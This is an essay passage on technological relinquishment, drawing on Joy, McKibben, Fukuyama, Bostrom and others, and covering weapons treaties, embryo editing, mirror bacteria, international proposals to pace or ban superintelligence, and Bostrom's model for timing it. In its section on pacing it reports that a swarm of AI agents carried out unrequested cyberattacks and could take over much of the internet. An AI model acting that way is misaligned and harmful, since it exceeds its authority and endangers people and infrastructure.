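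The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy mentions alongside the biological one, is a better precedent. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. However, Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

### Fleets, guns and buggies

In *Enough*, McKibben draws on the examples of Ming China, which gave up its great ocean fleets, Tokugawa Japan, which turned away from firearms, and the Amish.

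Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions as far as East Africa, with ships larger than any in Europe. Historians mostly explain the court's decision to stop the voyages by their cost, the Mongol threat on the northern border and a struggle between officials and the palace eunuchs who ran them. The decision was more like canceling an expensive space program than judging ocean travel harmful. The Ming government also restricted private trade by sea, but smuggling and piracy flourished along the coast until the court relaxed the rules in 1567.

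Japan's case is closer to what McKibben needs. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them on a very large scale. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country, they restricted gunmaking, and the technology barely advanced for more than two centuries. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which argues that Japan chose this largely for cultural reasons. Later historians have been more skeptical. David Howell, for instance, found that farmers kept many guns to hunt and to scare animals off their crops. The shoguns had also ended the civil wars and closed the country to most foreigners, so there was little reason to improve the guns. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

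Neither government asked its people, which is a problem for McKibben because he wants the decision to be democratic. That leaves the Amish as his best example. Amish congregations consider how a device would affect family and community before they allow it. Many forbid members to own a car but let them ride in one, because they worry that owning cars would scatter the community. Adults join by choice, and most people raised Amish stay.

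But the Amish give up technologies only for themselves. They don't need to persuade their neighbors, who provide the hospitals they use and the army that defends the country. Their example isn't enough for McKibben, who wants to stop germline engineering rather than just live without it, because he expects the children of parents who refuse it to fall behind. Amish children mostly avoid this problem because they don't usually compete with their neighbors for things like places at medical school.

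### Police states and cheats

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil accepted that some things should be off limits but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that thousands of ordinary projects in medicine, computing and materials all lead toward the powers Joy feared, so stopping them would take a totalitarian state. He thought a ban would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it without safeguards, and leave responsible people unable to build defenses. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, citing the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines, which rule out building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

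Kurzweil is right about broad bans, and Joy left himself open to this criticism by refusing to specify which research should stop. But Kurzweil exaggerates the choice. Dozens of democracies let chemical inspectors into private factories without becoming police states, and Britain has regulated embryo research for decades and is still good at it. A ban needs more coercion when the forbidden activity is smaller and more ordinary. Ordinary regulation can stop a few large facilities, but stopping anyone with a laptop from writing a certain program would require something close to what Kurzweil describes.

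John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the second kind of worry to AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that no government could verify a worldwide ban, because AI research needs no rare material and looks like any other programming. Countries that kept their promises would stop, and the others would develop the technology first. He wanted governments to support work on safe AI instead, so that it would arrive before dangerous AI.

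That argument was strong in 2010. It is weaker now because the most capable systems come out of an industrial process that is hard to hide. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out that one company in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, and one American company dominates their design. The data centers use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

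Miotti concedes that this may not last. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could cut the resources needed so far that monitoring becomes impossible, and terrorists might then be able to build such systems too. So he expects McGinnis to be right eventually. Miotti sees this as a reason to hurry, but it also means that a treaty would have to get stricter every year to achieve the same thing, perhaps restricting data centers at first and eventually research papers.

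### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

Scientists' restraint has been tested in two areas of biology, one of which is the germline engineering that McKibben opposed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the next year. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries forbid germline engineering. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of it since 2015, through a clause that Congress must renew every year.

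In May 2025 three organizations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. They have good reason to want one, since a scandal over edited babies could hurt their work on patients who are already ill. But a ten-year moratorium falls short of the permanent stop McKibben wanted. Meanwhile investors have started to fund research on embryo editing. Preventive, an American company whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, announced about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Both present their work as preventing disease, a purpose Fukuyama might permit.

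So far few people have had much reason to break the rules, because editing an embryo can cause unintended changes and couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos instead. This restraint will be harder to maintain if somebody makes the procedure reliable.

The other case is closer to what Joy had in mind. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in Science recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. The molecules of life have a handedness, as gloves do. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by shape and might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could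 then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward mirror cells themselves.

This is relinquishment in Joy's sense, because it stops a line of research long before there is anything to ban. It is also fine-grained in Kurzweil's sense, since the scientists would let work continue on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make long-lasting drugs. The difficulty is probably with work that falls between single molecules and whole cells. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would be very useful for making those drugs, but it would also be one of the main steps toward a mirror cell. Still, the people giving up mirror bacteria lost only a research project, since no company was selling the bacteria and no army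 was known to want them.

### From prohibition to pacing

AI is especially hard to give up. It has customers and investors, great powers are racing to develop it, and many of the people who now say it should slow down are building it.

Fukuyama used to dismiss the idea that AI might threaten human survival, but he opens *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), excerpted in RealClearBooks, by saying that he has "come to better appreciate the real dangers" of the technology. He discusses misuse that is already happening, such as fake videos that nobody can check, and cyberattacks on basic infrastructure. He sees a larger danger in people handing too much authority to machines, a subject he returned to in the podcast episode *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*. He had already studied delegation in his work on how governments control their own bureaucracies. His concern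 is also close to the Kaczynski passage about dependence on machines that had troubled Joy.

Miotti wrote the June 2026 article in Persuasion that calls for a treaty banning superintelligence. It is sometimes credited to Fukuyama, whose column appears in the same magazine, because an aggregator confused the two writers.

Miotti wants countries to prohibit superintelligence at home and to deter anyone outside the agreement with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He notes that the October 2025 call for a prohibition had supporters as far apart politically as Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. He answers the objection that great powers will never cooperate by pointing out that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the comparison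 is weaker than he suggests. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived because none has used them in war since then. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Miotti believes, it would be disastrous for even one country to build it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would also prohibit dangerous research, including any that would make the agreement harder to verify. This applies Joy's limit on "certain kinds of knowledge" and directly addresses the problem of improving algorithms, though it is hard to see how inspectors could detect an idea. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will doesn't exist. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds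 It, Everyone Dies*, cites the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties as precedents for verification. The nuclear and chemical treaties are, but the biological treaty has no verification system and shows the danger of going without one.

Some of that will appeared suddenly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that things were getting out of control. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that days later, on September 12, the four biggest AI labs, within nine hours of one another, endorsed a slower pace of development. Joy had hoped for this kind of act of conscience. Coxon's worked faster than Pasechnik's, probably because Coxon could speak in public and many of his colleagues already agreed with him.

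The companies endorsed pacing, not relinquishment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well.

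He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments finally try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. This is the inspection of companies that Joy proposed a quarter of a century earlier, but its weakness is that the companies have to invite the evaluators in. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits remain "company-controlled" until the commitments are firm and public.

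Amodei ranks possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared testing before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a general slowdown or pause. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. A cap is easier to accept than a ban because a rival who cheats a little gains only a little. Inspectors could count missiles, but there is no agreed way to measure how fast an AI system is improving itself. By December he had made the speed limit one of five principles for American legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the list but thinks the standards Anthropic sets for itself are still "woefully inadequate", and that the company is racing toward superintelligence while asking others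 to be careful.

China is the obvious obstacle. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the coordination required was "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if both sides agree on warning signs in advance and the brakes are enforceable, so that each side can be confident the other is constrained too. The Soviet biologists who assumed that the Americans were cheating had no way to check. Wagman's approach would give both sides a way, as long as what they need to inspect is still as large as a data center.

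People also disagree about who should decide. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would be setting the rules for everyone, protected by a waiver from antitrust law. He has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is still valid. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. This is a more democratic version of what McKibben asked for in 2003, but an assembly without a government behind it could not enforce its decisions.

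McKibben puts more faith in local politics. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* (2026), he welcomes the labs' "cold feet", which he says the fossil fuel industry never showed in forty years. He credits young AI workers like Coxon and the people who have fought data centers in their own towns, often over noise, water and electricity bills. He also thinks Senator Bernie Sanders may have been right to call for a moratorium. Three weeks later he went further and wrote of pulling the plug, "to the extent we still can".

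The data center campaigns are the closest thing yet to the public refusal McKibben imagined in *Enough*. They have an advantage over his older precedents because a town that can't inspect an algorithm can still refuse to supply a building with water and power. Wachter suggested that governments use the same method. But a town's refusal may only move the building to another county or country, and residents who object to the noise may be satisfied with a quieter data center.

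## Would giving up superhuman technology be a catastrophe in itself?

Some critics think a successful ban would itself be a disaster. People alive now would keep dying of aging and of diseases that the banned technology might have cured. Humanity might lose most of what it could have become. A civilization that stopped inventing might also fail to feed its people or survive a natural disaster. Answering one of these objections often leaves the others unanswered.

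### The people who would die

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, raised the issue of deaths within weeks of Joy's essay, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought relinquishment was unworkable and also "ethically appalling". He compared Joy's argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks hell. Joy's version works only if relinquishment also requires little sacrifice, but More thought it would require a great deal, because billions of people were ill or hungry and the new technologies might help them. He wrote that he also worried about human extinction, but saw it happening every day, one person at a time, through aging and death, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity".

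That phrase obscures the fact that when people die one by one, others live on and have children, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Extinction would also kill the billions More wants to save, so he has as much reason to fear it as Joy does. But he is right that Joy never weighs those people's deaths against the risk of extinction. More also argues that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he finds mere survival inadequate. This is less convincing, since plenty of people would settle for mere survival.

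Joy acknowledged that genetic engineering might soon treat or cure most diseases, and that the three technologies together could significantly lengthen the average life. But his answer was about immortality, which he called "certainly not the only possible utopian dream". He borrowed four utopias from the French writer Jacques Attali: Eternity, Liberty, Equality and Fraternity. Kurzweil's plan to live on in machines is a technological route to Eternity. Joy was more drawn to Fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others, and he thought Eternity was not worth a higher risk of extinction.

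This is a reasonable answer to Kurzweil, but it is not enough for a cancer patient, who wants a cure rather than a utopia. Joy could have said that most cures don't depend on the research he would stop, but he didn't, and he could hardly have shown it without specifying the research.

Nick Bostrom put a number on More's complaint. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It doesn't cite Joy, McKibben or Fukuyama. Bostrom argues that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

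Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might develop medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In that case, building superintelligence at once would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97 percent.

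A simpler, purely illustrative example shows why this result holds. Without the technology, a person lives 40 more years. If people build it, she dies at once with probability *p* and otherwise lives *L* more years. Her expected remaining life is then (1 − *p*) × *L* years, so building the technology lengthens it when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than 40.

| Years she lives if it works (*L*) | Building wins when the risk (*p*) is |
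|---|---|
| 1,000 | below 96% |
| 50 | below 20% |
| 40 | never low enough |

The answer depends largely on whether added years keep their value. Suppose someone with 40 ordinary years left thinks that living 1,000 more years would be only as good as living 60 ordinary ones. She should then accept a risk of extinction of up to 33 percent to get the longer life. She would refuse every risk only if she thought the extra years were worthless. To justify a 10 percent risk, the long life needs to be worth only about 44 ordinary years, and to justify 30 percent, the figure Joy took from Leslie, it needs to be worth about 57. So if only people now alive count, Joy's fear of extinction doesn't justify giving up the technology unless they put a very low value on living longer.

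But the example leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, the effects of long lives on society, and the option of waiting until the technology is safer. It also uses only averages. Bostrom says in a note that the probability could instead stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In that case, the same arithmetic supports killing 95 people in every 100 so that the other five can live for 1,000 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

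Bostrom knows the model is incomplete. In later versions he allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, which makes longer waits worthwhile. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would need to be considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner because they have less time to wait, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

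### Fukuyama against longer lives

Fukuyama has the most developed reason for doubting that added years are worth having. He grants that nearly everyone wants them, but in a 2002 talk he called life extension "individually rational and desirable but socially disastrous". The following year, debating Ronald Bailey, he described it as a negative externality, a harm that one person's choice imposes on others, like pollution (Fukuyama and Bailey (2003), in *What are the Possibilities and the Pitfalls in Aging Research*). He still takes this view in *Against Life Extension*, where he also calls the past century's gains in longevity a remarkable achievement.

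Fukuyama thinks people form their outlook by early adulthood and seldom change it, so societies adapt mainly as one generation replaces another. If people lived very long lives, a man might compete for a job with his great-great-grandchildren. Fukuyama, whose mother spent her last couple of years in a nursing home, also expects the body's faculties to fail at different times, so that medicine would add years of dementia or disability.

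Some evidence supports the joke. In a 2019 study of 452 eminent life scientists who died early, the economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues found that outsiders published markedly more in the scientists' fields after the deaths. But events have contradicted Fukuyama's favorite example. In 2002 he said that only Russians over 65 voted Communist and that the party would disappear once they had died. In 2021, when the survivors of that group were at least 84, the party came second in the parliamentary election with about 19 percent of the vote. Russian elections are far from free, and many of those voters were probably protesting against the government, but younger people had clearly replaced the old ones. People also change their minds. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to about 70 percent in 2021, much too fast for deaths alone to explain.

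Bailey answered that the aim of the research was to keep people "younger longer". He asked which research an opponent would stop, since any treatment for cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's also lengthens life. He added that newcomers don't have to wait for their elders to die. For example, Bill Gates started his own company instead of working his way up at IBM, and voters can replace politicians. In *Fukuyama's Perfectly Horrifying Example* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan similarly asks why people cry at funerals if another year of someone's healthy life makes others worse off.

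Even if Fukuyama is right about the social harm, he has not shown that it outweighs the benefit. When Walker suggested that a full accounting might favor longevity, Fukuyama said it was hard to see what the benefit would be, apart from accumulated experience that tends to go out of date. He left out the extra years of life. Driving also harms other people, but nobody would assess it without counting the benefit of the journeys. Term limits and compulsory retirement could bring in new people while doing far less harm than death.

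Fukuyama has a deeper objection to longer lives that doesn't depend on how they would affect society. He doubts that a life of 150 years is twice as good as one of 75, and asks what people want the extra years for. He told Bailey that the noblest virtues had always belonged to people willing to risk their lives for something greater. He thinks Nietzsche's "last man", who wants only comfort and safety, would subscribe to Life Extension magazine. Fukuyama returned to this figure in a 2026 memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*. Bailey, reviewing it for Reason, says Fukuyama has long argued that people are the only creatures who willingly risk death for abstract ideals. But someone who expected to live for centuries could still risk her life for an ideal, and she would be risking more years than people do now.

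In November, *Cosplaying as the Last Man* (Hanania, 2026) introduced an interview with Fukuyama about the memoir. Hanania called Fukuyama's concerns legitimate, but thought the benefits were so great that people could surely find ways to deal with the problems "short of accepting disease and death".

McKibben would probably also deny that added years keep their full value, since he thinks limits give effort its meaning. Bostrom discusses a similar view, that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy. He accepts that this view would justify waiting much longer for superintelligence, but he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that people past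 seventy value their lives, though it can't show how anyone would feel at 300.

Fukuyama never proposed to stop this research. He told Bailey's audience that he was not arguing for blocking or even regulating it, because that was "simply not doable". More's charge therefore applies to Fukuyama's values, since he would regret the research succeeding, but not to his policy. McKibben accepts treatments for people who are already ill, so the charge hardly applied to him in 2003. It applies more now that he writes of pulling the plug on AI.

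### The future that people would lose

The second charge concerns people who don't exist yet. *Engineering Existential Risks* quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he listed permanent stagnation as one way to lose that potential. In this scenario, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. By this standard, a world that gave up superhuman technology forever would probably have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it were healthy and content.

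In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had tried to measure the loss by estimating how many people could live in the local supercluster of galaxies if humanity colonized it. On his low estimate, each second of delay loses a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. A delay of some decades uses up a tiny part of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

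Anyone who accepts this calculation has a strong reason to be as cautious as Joy, as long as the caution eventually ends. There is reason to be patient if we count everyone who might ever live, but counting only people now alive favors hurrying. A permanent stop does badly either way, unless the danger never falls.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), starts from a worry much like Joy's, that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. He too judges a catastrophe by the long-term potential it destroys, and he thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if the world renounced all further technological progress. In his 2004 reply to Fukuyama, Bostrom objected that individuals would forgo benefits, but he did not accuse him of risking an existential catastrophe.

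Joy did not answer this charge directly, but his essay suggests how he would. He quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined intelligent creatures discovering science on many planets. Some set limits on what anyone may do and survive a "time of perils", while others perish. On this view, limits make a civilization's long future possible. Joy also accepts that humans will almost certainly have to leave Earth in about five billion years, so he presumably didn't want technology to stand still until then.

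McKibben thinks people should stop now because going ahead would destroy something that nobody could get back. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk includes the destruction of potential for "desirable future development", but McKibben would deny that a posthuman future is desirable. Fukuyama would probably agree, since he thinks equal rights depend on human nature. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that almost every ethical view condemns extinction, but how bad stagnation is depends heavily on what someone hopes the future will contain. Bostrom would count a million years of people raising children and running marathons as stagnation, while McKibben would consider it a success.

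Bostrom's definition can't settle that disagreement. McKibben does have one advantage, because germline changes are harder to reverse than a decision to wait. That is a reason to keep the choice open, but not to give up the technology for good. Giving it up for good would impose his idea of a good life on people not yet born, much as he accuses parents of doing when they design their children.

### Food and asteroids

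Richard Jones, a British physicist, agreed with much of what McKibben wrote about being human and shared his dislike of a posthuman future. But in *Not Enough (Yet)*, his review of *Enough* on Soft Machines, he argued that present technology can't support the present population for long. Citing Vaclav Smil's *Enriching the Earth*, he wrote that farming without artificial nitrogen fertilizer could feed only 40 percent of the world's people on average diets, or half of them on frugal ones. Making the fertilizer burns a great deal of fossil fuel, and the runoff damages rivers and seas. Jones concluded that the world would need cleaner energy and water and better medicine, and that nanotechnology should help provide them.

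McKibben never asked farmers to give up fertilizer, and he has since become one of the best-known advocates of solar power. He can welcome better solar panels and still oppose designed children. Joy could similarly accept ordinary nanoscale materials, because a ban on machines that copy themselves would not cover them. Jones has a good argument against stopping at today's technology, but people can give up one technology without giving up progress. His argument would apply to Joy or McKibben only if sustainable farming or energy turned out to depend on something they want to forbid.

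The same goes for natural disasters. Ord puts the risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a delay of a thousand years adds about a one in 1,000 chance of extinction, far less than the risks Joy feared. Some defenses also don't need superhuman technology. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

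Existing dangers are a better reason for continuing to develop technology. A world that froze its technology today would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer diseases, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Joy instead wanted to give up more, by cutting the world's nuclear weapons to 100, which he believed would end their threat of extinction. If countries refuse, the case for better defenses becomes stronger, but that doesn't mean they have to include superintelligence.

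### A pause that might never end

Bostrom's objection to permanent relinquishment is compatible with a pause. In his basic timing model, the danger of building superintelligence falls by a fixed fraction each year, and people choose the date that gives them the most expected years of life. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the danger is about 19 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, the best wait is only eight months. When the danger is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to build superintelligence, so the model can also support Joy's case for relinquishment.

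He thinks a pause would do the most good late, once researchers have the finished system and can test it before releasing it widely. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing too early might achieve little and leave people less willing to pause again.

Bostrom also fears that a pause would drift into what he calls "permanent relinquishment". He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, while older and sicker people die. He thinks an international prohibition carries the greatest risk of this, because tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. The features that make a ban effective would also make it hard to end. An expiry date or a clear test for lifting the ban would help, although governments could extend the date or argue about the test.

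Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no time limit, but that they also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world prepare for superintelligence. McKibben could support their ban on AI, but not their plan for ending it.

McKibben's refusal of germline engineering is the clearest case of permanent renunciation among the three, because greater safety would not change his mind. Joy gave no end date for his limits, but his reason for them would disappear if the danger did. Fukuyama said in 2002 that stopping the growth of scientific knowledge was neither possible nor desirable, which puts him at odds with Joy. The regulator Fukuyama wanted could also reverse a mistaken decision.
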